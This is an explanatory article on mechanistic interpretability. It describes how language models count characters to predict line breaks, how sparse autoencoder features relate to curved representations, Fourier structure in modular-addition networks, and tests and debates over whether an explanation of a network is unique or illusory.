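Emails, source code and court rulings often have a maximum line length. To continue such a text, a model has to predict a line break when the next word would no longer fit, although its tokens don't come with character counts. In one test prompt, lines hold at most 50 characters and the current line has reached 42. Adding a space and "tin" would bring it to 46, which fits, but adding a space and "aluminum" would bring it to 51. The model needs the count so far, the line width and the length of the word it is about to write.

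The researchers removed the line breaks from ordinary prose and rewrapped it at widths from 15 to 150 characters. By the third line, Haiku predicted the breaks with high probability at every width.

### Why the count lies on a rippled curve

After layer 1, a linear probe predicted the character count with an R² of 0.985. This doesn't show that the model stores the count along a straight line, because the probe only needs one direction along which the activations rise with the count. Gurnee and colleagues averaged the layer-2 residual stream over all tokens with the same count, which gave 150 vectors, and applied PCA. Six components explained 95 per cent of the variance. The vectors trace a twisting curve like a helix in the first three components and a more complicated curve in the next three.

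A curve that bends through six dimensions is a compromise between two simpler ways to store 150 counts. On a straight line, neighbouring counts would have to be far enough apart to stand out from noise, so the last vector would be about 150 times as long as the first. Giving each count its own dimension would avoid this but use 150 dimensions.

The curve also ripples. As two counts move apart, the similarity of their vectors falls below zero and then rises again. Gurnee and colleagues explain this with a simplified case. Suppose we want 150 vectors around a circle, each similar to its near neighbours and orthogonal to the rest. The table of similarities is circulant, so its eigenvectors are waves, as they were for months. The best five-dimensional approximation keeps the constant and the waves of frequencies 1 and 2. If the original peak is very narrow, these five have nearly equal weight,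 and two vectors an angle θ apart have a similarity of about

$$\frac{1+2\cos\theta+2\cos2\theta}{5}.$$

This similarity falls from 1 to zero at 72°, reaches −0.25 at about 104° and rises to 0.2 on the opposite side of the circle. The oscillation comes from compressing the similarities into five dimensions and was absent from the ones we specified.

Fourier components describe the model's representation of character counts well, even though the counts don't wrap around. On the real curve, they explained at most 10 per cent less variance than the same number of principal components, which explain the most variance possible. They don't capture the model's coarser representation of higher counts. The good fit is weak evidence, and less informative than how the model uses the curve, because PCA produces wave-like components from almost any smooth curve.

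### Rotating one curve against another

The token for a line break represents the width of the line it ends, using a second curve of the same kind. To compute how much room is left, the model has to compare this width with the current count. Attention heads do this by taking the dot product of transformed vectors from the current token and an earlier one. If both numbers lay on straight lines, the product would grow with each of them instead of peaking where they match.

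On a circle, a rotation solves the problem. Let $p(i)=(\cos wi,\sin wi)$ be the position of count i, and let R rotate the circle by the angle wε. For a line width k,

$$\bigl(R\,p(i)\bigr)^{\top}p(k)=\cos\bigl(w(k-i-\varepsilon)\bigr).$$

The product is largest when k exceeds i by ε, so the head attends most to the previous line break when about ε characters remain on the line, whatever the line width.

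To check this in Haiku, the researchers trained 150 probes for the count and 150 for the width. In the residual stream, each count's probe was most similar to the probe for the same width, but their cosine similarity was only about 0.25. After the transformation in one of these *boundary heads*, each count's probe was most similar to the probe for a slightly larger width, with a cosine similarity close to 1. A random head in the same layer showed almost none of this structure.

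The linear map that slides the curve along itself is better evidence for waves than the fit, because most curves that bend this much have no such map. The map alone doesn't require waves, since a matrix can also turn (1, x) into (1, x + ε). But if the matrix also preserves every vector's length, the curve has to consist of sinusoids, although their frequencies need not be whole numbers.

One boundary head isn't enough to determine how many characters remain, because the first head's output is nearly the same for 5 and 17. Haiku has several boundary heads, each with a different offset. Their summed output spreads the possible numbers of remaining characters evenly along a curve, and two components explain 92 per cent of its variance.

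Near the end of the model, the number of characters remaining on the line and the length of the next word are represented in almost orthogonal directions, so a flat boundary can separate words that fit from words that don't. Gurnee and colleagues derived such a boundary from average activations and tested it on real text. In random pairs of one token followed by a line break and one not, the token before the break scored higher 91 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

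### Changing the count

Three interventions support this account. Removing the leading components of the count from one early layer greatly increased the loss when the next token was a line break, and had little effect otherwise. In the "aluminum" prompt, replacing the average vector for 42 characters with the one for another count changed whether the model broke the line. Making the replacement in only six dimensions was enough to change this.

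In the third experiment, the researchers tried to disrupt the heads. In files that record changes to code, the string "@@" can mark a place where counting should restart. Inserting it into the "aluminum" prompt drew the heads' attention away from the line breaks and disrupted the prediction of a new break, which had a probability of 0.79 without the string. Most of 180 other two-character strings had only a moderate effect. This supports the role of the heads but doesn't test the shape of the curve.

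*Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (Sinii and Balagansky, 2026) looked for the same curve in Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Pythia models. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (Todd, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) found that three components explain 96.8 per cent of the variance between counts in Llama-3.1-8B. Removing them sharply increased the model's errors, while removing three random directions had little or no effect.

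Todd and colleagues then trained the model to place its counts on a perfect helix, without training it on the correct line breaks. The average error fell from 13.5 characters to 7.3, compared with 4.6 after ordinary training on the task. But copying just the improved helix coordinates into the original model reduced the error only to 12.9, so most of the improvement must have come from changes outside those three coordinates. The same happened with questions about months, where training on ideal circles raised accuracy from 36.3 to 73.3 per cent, but copying only the circle coordinates raised it to just 37.3.

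### Ten features or one curve

Gurnee and colleagues did not start from the curve. They found it through features, which they learned with a relative of the sparse autoencoders that had revealed the circles for days and months. For an activation vector x, a sparse autoencoder computes

$$z=\mathrm{ReLU}(xW+b),\qquad \hat x=zD.$$

The rows of D are the features' directions, z contains the features' activities, most of which are zero, and $\hat x$ is the reconstructed vector. The directions usually outnumber the dimensions of x, so they are not a basis, and the same vector can be described in many ways. The training penalty favours descriptions that use few active features. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues used this method in *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023) to extract many interpretable features from a one-layer transformer.

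The *crosscoder* used for Haiku reconstructs the activations of several layers from one list of features. Ten of its 10 million features rise and fall smoothly with the character count. One is active from about 35 to 55 characters and another from about 45 to 65, and the ranges get wider at higher counts. Only two or three are active at a time, and their relative strengths indicate the count. Reconstructing the activations from these ten features alone reproduces the curve closely, with slight kinks near each feature's direction.

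The features and the curve therefore describe the same object. The advantage of features is that nobody has to name the quantity in advance. The researchers first tried probes and patching but made little progress, because they didn't yet know that the model represents count and width as separate quantities, or that it stores the width only at line breaks. They learned both facts from the features.

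Describing the computation with features carries what Gurnee and colleagues call a "complexity tax". If ten features represent the character count and ten the line width, a boundary head's computation is a table of 100 interactions, whereas on the curves it is one rotation. The features were also hard to recognise. Dozens seemed vaguely related to line breaks until the researchers plotted their activity on text with known character counts. The curves make the computation simple to describe, but finding them takes a lot of work and a variable that can be labelled on every token, which is easy for character counts but much harder for most concepts.

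Features also interact with one another. In a small model that writes stories, *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* tested keeping only the largest feature at each neuron. An ordinary crosscoder kept 10 per cent of the performance that its full reconstruction recovered. Adding a penalty on interactions during training raised this to 63 per cent.

### Finding curves without labels

The ten counting features are unusually tidy. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, trained five types of sparse autoencoder on Llama-3.1-8B and examined concepts such as days, colours, temperatures and years. For a curve that spans three dimensions, the reconstruction kept improving well beyond the three features that would ideally be enough. For years, most of the autoencoders learned some features for the last digit, each active for one year in every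 decade, and others for the decade itself.

To group features from the same curve automatically, Bhalla and colleagues recorded only whether each feature was active and fitted an *Ising model*, a model from physics that assigns a coupling to each pair of features. After accounting for all the other features, the coupling is positive if the two tend to be active together and negative if they tend to exclude each other. A strong coupling of either sign suggests that both features belong to the same curve, because features for distant parts of a curve are rarely active together and so can have a negative coupling.

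The couplings clearly separated days, colours and temperatures, with three features each, but the similarity of the features' directions, which Engels and colleagues had used to find circles, did not. Without labels, the method recovered groups for temperature, colour and political bias, as well as an unfamiliar one for the degree of uncertainty in scientific measurements. Bhalla and colleagues still consider it a workaround, because many features respond to several concepts and blur the groups. *From Directions to Regions* (2026) divides the activations into local regions, each with a few directions of its own, instead of using a single global list of directions.

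### Recovering the Fourier solution blind

Nobody knows the complete set of curves that such a method should find in a language model. Networks that add modulo 113 are a fairer test because the answer is a known, short list of frequencies.

In *The Local Interaction Basis*, Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues (2024) ran this test on a method that looks for directions the next layer uses. The method applies PCA, drops directions that hardly vary and rescales the others to equal variance. It then calculates how small changes along each direction affect the next layer, rotates the axes to line up with the strongest effects and drops directions with no effect.

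Five transformers were trained from different random starts, and the ten most important directions were taken from each of three layers. The table shows how many of these 30 directions were almost pure, meaning that a single Fourier term explained over 90 per cent of the variance.

| Method | Network 0 | Network 1 | Network 2 | Network 3 | Network 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local interaction basis | 14 | 13 | 18 | 16 | 13 | 74 of 150 |
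| PCA | 16 | 13 | 18 | 16 | 5 | 68 of 150 |

Both methods found many of the waves without any information about frequencies, but PCA did at least as well in four of the five networks. The other directions are not all failures, since later layers can usefully mix frequencies. The new method was better at leaving out directions that don't affect the answer. In the middle layer, it kept three such directions across the five networks, while PCA kept about 14. Grouping the directions into one module per frequency worked only sometimes. On GPT-2 small, the new method's directions were no easier to interpret than PCA's.

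PCA probably does well here because the task's symmetry makes PCA return waves, as with months. It can mix two frequencies if they are equally strong, which might explain network 4. *Feature Identification via the Empirical NTK* (2025) compares the Fourier features with the eigenvectors of a different table, which measures how similarly two inputs' outputs respond to small weight changes. The same symmetry affects this comparison. If a network treats all shifts alike, those eigenvectors are waves too, so only the order of their frequencies is informative.

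There seems to be no published test of whether plain sparse autoencoders recover these frequencies, and there is reason to doubt they would. The Fourier solution uses few frequencies, but it uses all of them on every input. In the network of Nanda and colleagues, nearly every number's embedding has about a dozen nonzero Fourier coordinates. An autoencoder with 113 features could give each number its own direction and rebuild every embedding from one active feature. Training for sparsity favours this look-up table, which does not reveal the frequencies. *Successor Heads* (2023) notes that sparse autoencoders can recover known directions from artificial data, but each example in that data combined only a few directions.

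*Parameter decomposition* splits a network's weights instead of its activations. According to *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026), the components must add up to the original weights, and each input should require as few of them as possible. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) trains a function to predict which components are unnecessary for an input, then shrinks those by random amounts to check that the output stays the same. The method recovered the known mechanisms in all of its toy models. Goodfire, an interpretability company, applied a later version to a language model with 67 million parameters.

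Published tests of parameter decomposition don't seem to include modular addition either, which would pose a similar difficulty. If every input needs all the key frequencies, favoring few components per input would do little to separate the frequencies.

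## How to test whether a basis belongs to the model

Waves, cosets and curves in a network's activity can come from the network itself, from its training data or from the method of analysis. Seven tests help distinguish these sources. The table lists them roughly from weakest to strongest, although a careless ablation can be less informative than a careful comparison of spectra.

| Test | What a pass makes unlikely | What can still be wrong |
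|---|---|---|
| 1. Sparseness against chance | Random numbers would look the same | Smooth data or the training text may produce the pattern |
| 2. Rival bases with equally many terms | Any description of this size would fit | All the rivals may be poor |
| 3. Shuffled or relabelled inputs | The method finds the pattern under any labelling | The pattern may reflect only smoothness along the labels |
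| 4. Held-out inputs | The fit is an accident of the examples used | The network may ignore what the fit describes |
| 5. Ablation inside and outside the chosen directions | The answer doesn't depend on these directions | The network may use them in some other way |
| 6. Predictions of new interventions | The account fits only the effects already seen | A rival account may make the same predictions |
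| 7. Guarantees on behaviour | Unexplained parts often change the answer | A different explanation may give an equally good guarantee |

### A chance calculation modulo 113

Modulo 113, each of the 56 frequencies covers two of the 113 Fourier directions. A random embedding table's *energy* (the sum of its squared entries) should be spread about evenly across these directions, so each frequency should hold about 2/113 of it, or 1.8 per cent. Any three frequencies chosen in advance should hold about 6/113, or 5.3 per cent.

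Analysts usually pick the three strongest frequencies after looking at the data, which raises the share of variation those frequencies would account for by chance. In a single random column, the three strongest account for about 20 per cent of the variation on average. Fluctuations average out over many columns, so in a random table with 128 columns the share is only about 6.3 per cent.

A 2026 study comparing the dihedral and dicyclic groups first calibrated its method on addition modulo 113, where the answer was known. In the trained transformer, three frequencies held 94.0 per cent of the embedding's energy, far more than expected by chance. A copy saved before the network grokked had a nearly flat spectrum. Both copies had the same architecture and training pairs, so these alone can't explain the peaks.

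Comparing trained weights with random numbers isn't always a strict enough test. *Grokking From Abstraction to Intelligence* (2026) also compared them with a network that had fixed random Fourier features. The trained weights were more than three times as concentrated on particular frequencies, which suggests that training had selected a few waves.

*Structuring Sparsity* (2026) examined how the image network InceptionV1 responds to curves at different orientations. The response contained a main wave and two faster ones, which might have been only noise. To test this, the paper compared the response with artificial data containing only the main wave and matched noise. Each faster wave accounted for 0.04 per cent of the variance in the artificial data and about a hundred times as much in the real network.

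### Rivals, shuffles and new inputs

A description with more adjustable terms usually fits better, so a fair comparison gives each basis the same number of terms. Learned directions sometimes score only slightly higher than the alternatives. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) reviews tests of sparse autoencoders in which researchers froze or constrained some of the parameters. These restricted versions scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for fully trained ones, and 0.69 against 0.72 on a probing test. A high score on these measures is therefore weak evidence that an autoencoder has found the model's own directions.

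Choosing the deciding measure before running the comparison also helps, because someone who picks it afterwards can often find one that favours their preferred basis. In a Llama 3.2 model, *A Gauge Theory of Superposition* (2026) replaced learned bases with random ones of the same shape. Two geometric measures rose sharply, as expected if the learned bases fitted the model, but the median of a third fell from 8.1 to 3.9.

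Shuffling the inputs, as in the control for the helix, tests whether a method would find the same pattern under any labelling. But shuffling also destroys smoothness, so waves that come only from smoothness will still pass the test. *What Topological and Geometric Structure Do Biological Foundation Models Learn?* (2026) used a series of controls that preserved progressively more of the data's ordinary structure, and many patterns that survived simple shuffling disappeared under the stricter controls. To find out whether a pattern comes from the training data, researchers may have to change the data and retrain the model, as in the experiment that redrew the numbers in a text at random.

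Held-out inputs protect against overfitting only if they are not used to choose the layer, period or frequency. *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models* (2026) measured this kind of overfitting in models of brain recordings. Choosing the probed layer on validation data instead of test data lowered the best score by 0.034 on average and by up to 0.191. It also eliminated an intermediate layer's apparent advantage over the output layer in 9 of 36 comparisons.

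### Changing the network

In the calibration run, removing any one of the three strong frequencies from the embedding raised the test loss by 9.0 to 17.4. The resulting loss was far worse than that of uniform guessing, so the damaged network assigned high probability to wrong answers. Removing any one of the other 53 frequencies raised the loss by at most 0.047. Keeping only the three strong frequencies lowered accuracy from 99.77 to 97.4 per cent, so the weak ones still mattered slightly as a group.

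The contrast between inside and outside is essential because removing enough of anything will damage a network. Even with that contrast, ablation may not reveal what the removed part does. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, selected 12 neurons in a small Qwen model that answered questions about capital cities. Setting them to zero reduced the right answer's lead by 27 per cent, while setting 12 random neurons to zero hardly changed it. But replacing the selected neurons' values with their values from questions about other capitals also hardly changed the lead. The values were nearly the same on every question, so the model depended on these neurons but apparently didn't use them to tell one capital from another.

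Predicting the effect of a new intervention is harder than explaining one already seen. Erramilli tested an additive account of how GPT-2 small chooses between two names. Removing three attention heads that copy the right name lowered its lead over the wrong one by 0.463, and removing eight backup heads lowered it by 0.350. If these effects added up, removing both groups would lower the lead by 0.813, but it fell by 1.869 because the backup heads matter much more once the copying heads are gone.

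A guarantee, like the compact proofs for permutation networks, goes further by limiting the harm that everything outside the explanation could do.

### What the textbook formula left out

In the calibration run, the researcher also compared the logits with the textbook formula, a weighted sum of cos(w(a + b − c)) at the three strong frequencies. The formula explained about 55 per cent of the logits' variance, although the researcher had predicted over 90 per cent. A similar formula explained 95 per cent in the network that Nanda and colleagues studied.

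The gap doesn't point to a different basis. The logits depended on a and b almost entirely through their sum, and most of the unexplained variance came from a few terms built from the same three frequencies. One kind of term arises when the output weights treat cosines and sines unequally. Let s = a + b, and let A and B be the weights on the two products in step 3 of the algorithm:

$$A\cos ws\cos wc+B\sin ws\sin wc=\frac{A+B}{2}\cos\bigl(w(s-c)\bigr)+\frac{A-B}{2}\cos\bigl(w(s+c)\bigr).$$

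If A equals B, only the textbook term remains. If A is twice B, the textbook term explains 90 per cent of the variance and the other term explains the remaining 10. The ReLU layer adds higher-order terms. A memorised look-up table would spread the unexplained variance over thousands of terms.

The network relied on three frequencies, but the formula was an idealised description of how it used them. The 55 per cent is a share of variance, which includes differences between the logits of wrong answers. Most of those differences don't affect which answer has the highest logit, so the figure doesn't measure how often the formula would give the right answer.

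### Many explanations that pass

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, asked whether causal tests leave only one explanation standing. They trained networks small enough for an extensive search of the candidates. One network had two hidden layers of three units and computed *exclusive or*, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. They searched it in two ways:

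- *Parts first.* They kept some units and connections and removed the rest. In 85 cases, the remaining network still gave every answer correctly. Each of these smaller networks had 535.8 consistent interpretations as logic gates on average, or 45,543 in total.
- *Algorithm first.* They took two ways of building exclusive or from simpler gates and looked for units that could hold the intermediate values. They found 159 placements that passed every activation-patching test, including some for each algorithm.

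As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the first search and from 8 to 3,700 in the second. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

These counts are high partly because the task is simple. Exclusive or has only four combinations of inputs (apart from added noise) and a yes-or-no answer, which leaves few ways to rule out a wrong explanation. Networks that had to compute several logic functions at once had significantly fewer explanations, at least up to four functions. An explanation of addition modulo 113 has to match 113 logits for each of 12,769 input pairs, which should rule out far more candidates.

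The ambiguity remains in larger models. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) found structurally different circuits with the same function in Pythia models of up to 1.4 billion parameters. Yavuz tested three small language models on two-step questions, such as one about *The Lion King* where the model must first identify Simba to reach the answer, Scar. Copying the activity of 12 neurons from a question about the first step often made the model prefer "Simba". Copying all 12 changed the preferred answer in 28 cases, and in 17 of those, either of two subsets with no neurons in common was enough to change it.

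Two such subsets aren't necessarily rival explanations. Both may contribute to one computation, with more activity than it needs to change the answer.

### A direction that works through a dormant pathway

Some methods learn a basis by testing how changes to the model's activity affect its output. One of these, *distributed alignment search*, trains a direction so that copying activity along it changes the model's answer as intended. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) argued in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that such a direction can do this without representing anything the model normally uses.

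One example is a network with one input, x, and three hidden units with activations (x, 0, x). The output is twice the second activation plus the third, so it always equals x. The first unit is *disconnected*, because the output ignores it. The second is *dormant*, because it is always zero. Only the third carries the input to the output.

Suppose we run the network on 1 and copy in activity from a run on 5, but only along the direction (1, 1, 0). The hidden activations change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as in the run on 5, even though the third unit hasn't changed. The patch works because the disconnected unit's activity differs between the two runs, and copying that difference along (1, 1, 0) also activates the dormant unit.

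Makelov and colleagues found a similar direction in an MLP layer of GPT-2 small, on sentences where the model must name the person who receives something. Patching along this direction reduced the correct name's lead by 46.7 per cent, while patching the whole layer increased it by 8 per cent. When they removed the part of the direction that the layer's output weights map to zero, the reduction fell to 13.5 per cent. A direction in the residual stream passed this check, as its reduction fell only from 140.7 per cent to 127.5 per cent.

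Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) rejected the term "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. If we rotate the first two hidden axes by 45 degrees, the toy network computes x − x + x. The dormant pathway then consists of two signals that cancel, and the patch changes only one of them. In this basis, the suspect direction copies the input just as the third unit does.

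Makelov and colleagues accept this for the toy network. They argue that in a language model such a rotation would have to mix the MLP layer with other components, and they find it implausible that so many layers contain pairs of signals that cancel. Whether the direction counts as an illusion therefore depends partly on which changes of basis an analyst allows.

In their reply, Wu, Geiger and colleagues also claim that the check used on GPT-2 would reject even the toy network's third unit. After removing the ignored part, they get an output of 1.8 instead of 5. But patching along a line requires a vector of length 1, and they leave the remaining vector shorter than that. When it is rescaled to length 1, the output is 5. The output depends on only one direction in the hidden space, so the suspect direction also gives 5, and the toy network can't show whether the check works.

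Their criticism of the experiments is more persuasive. The MLP direction changed the predicted name in only 4.2 per cent of cases. Makelov and colleagues reply that one component can matter without changing the answer alone, since several such components together could. In a second experiment, about facts, Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Such a direction may only produce one memorised answer.

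Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) explain in *Whose Effect Is It?* how patching a learned direction can have more effect than patching the whole state that contains it. They prove that the effects of patching along orthogonal directions approximately add up to the effect of patching the whole state. In the toy network, the directions (1, 1, 0), (1, −1, 0) and (0, 0, 1) change the output by 4, −4 and 4, which add up to 4. A direction has a larger effect than the whole state if the remaining directions push the output the opposite way, and training that rewards a larger effect will favour such directions.

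For example, in a small Qwen model reading film reviews, a learned direction just before the output moved the answer 2.98 times as far as replacing the entire input did. When Tanyel and Ayvaz instead trained directions to match the effect of replacing the whole input, most of the excess disappeared across 14 models. They recommend always reporting the effect of patching the whole state for comparison. This comparison would not help detect the direction in the toy network, because patching that direction has the same effect as patching the whole state.

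A Fourier basis is less vulnerable to this problem because its waves aren't trained to change the model's answer. The risk returns if an analyst tries many periods or layers and reports only those with the largest effects.

### One computation in two bases

Erramilli used Tracr, which compiles programs into transformers, to study a computation whose steps are known. The program detects A followed by B in sequences of the letters A, B and C. One of the two bases included the compiler's finished "A then B" coordinate, and the other contained only labels for the previous and current letters.

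The detector is additive in the first basis, where a single coordinate gives its value, but in the second it is a product of two coordinates. Let u be 1 if the previous letter is A and 0 otherwise, and let v be 1 if the current letter is B and 0 otherwise. The detector is uv. If the three letters are equally common and independent, uv has a variance of 8/81. The best weighted sum of u and v has a variance of 4/81, so an additive model can explain only half of the detector's variance. In the experiment, the additive model explained about half, and adding products of pairs of coordinates raised this to 100 per cent.

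To check that the output used the detector, Erramilli removed the detector's coordinates just before the output and then wrote back a reconstruction. The version built from sums restored only about 55 per cent of the output's variance, while the one with products restored all of it. In one program, removing the detector made the output worse than a constant guess. This was a side effect of setting both the "true" and "false" coordinates to zero, which never happens normally.

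The program is the same in both bases, so whether the computation is additive depends on the coordinates. A researcher needs the finished detector to change the output, and the two letters and their product to understand how the network forms that detector.

### Is uniqueness the right demand?

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) contrasts realists, who think a network implements one particular algorithm, with pragmatists, who judge an explanation by its usefulness. A realist needs evidence that singles out that algorithm, and simplicity isn't always enough. In one of the paper's examples, a symmetry of the model exchanges two equally small explanations, so any criterion that respects the symmetry ranks them equally. Méloux and colleagues compare this to classical mechanics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations describe different underlying quantities but make the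 same predictions.

Requiring a basis to be unique seems too strict. Even in modular addition, rotating the cosine and sine axes of one frequency within their plane gives another basis that passes the same tests, so the evidence identifies the plane but not the axes.

An analyst can test two descriptions of a network against each other if they predict different results for some experiment. Two choices of axes in the same plane predict the same results, so the analyst can use whichever is more convenient. The Clock and Pizza algorithms, however, predict different results for numbers on nearly opposite sides of a circle. When two accounts of the same network make different predictions, both may be useful without both being correct.
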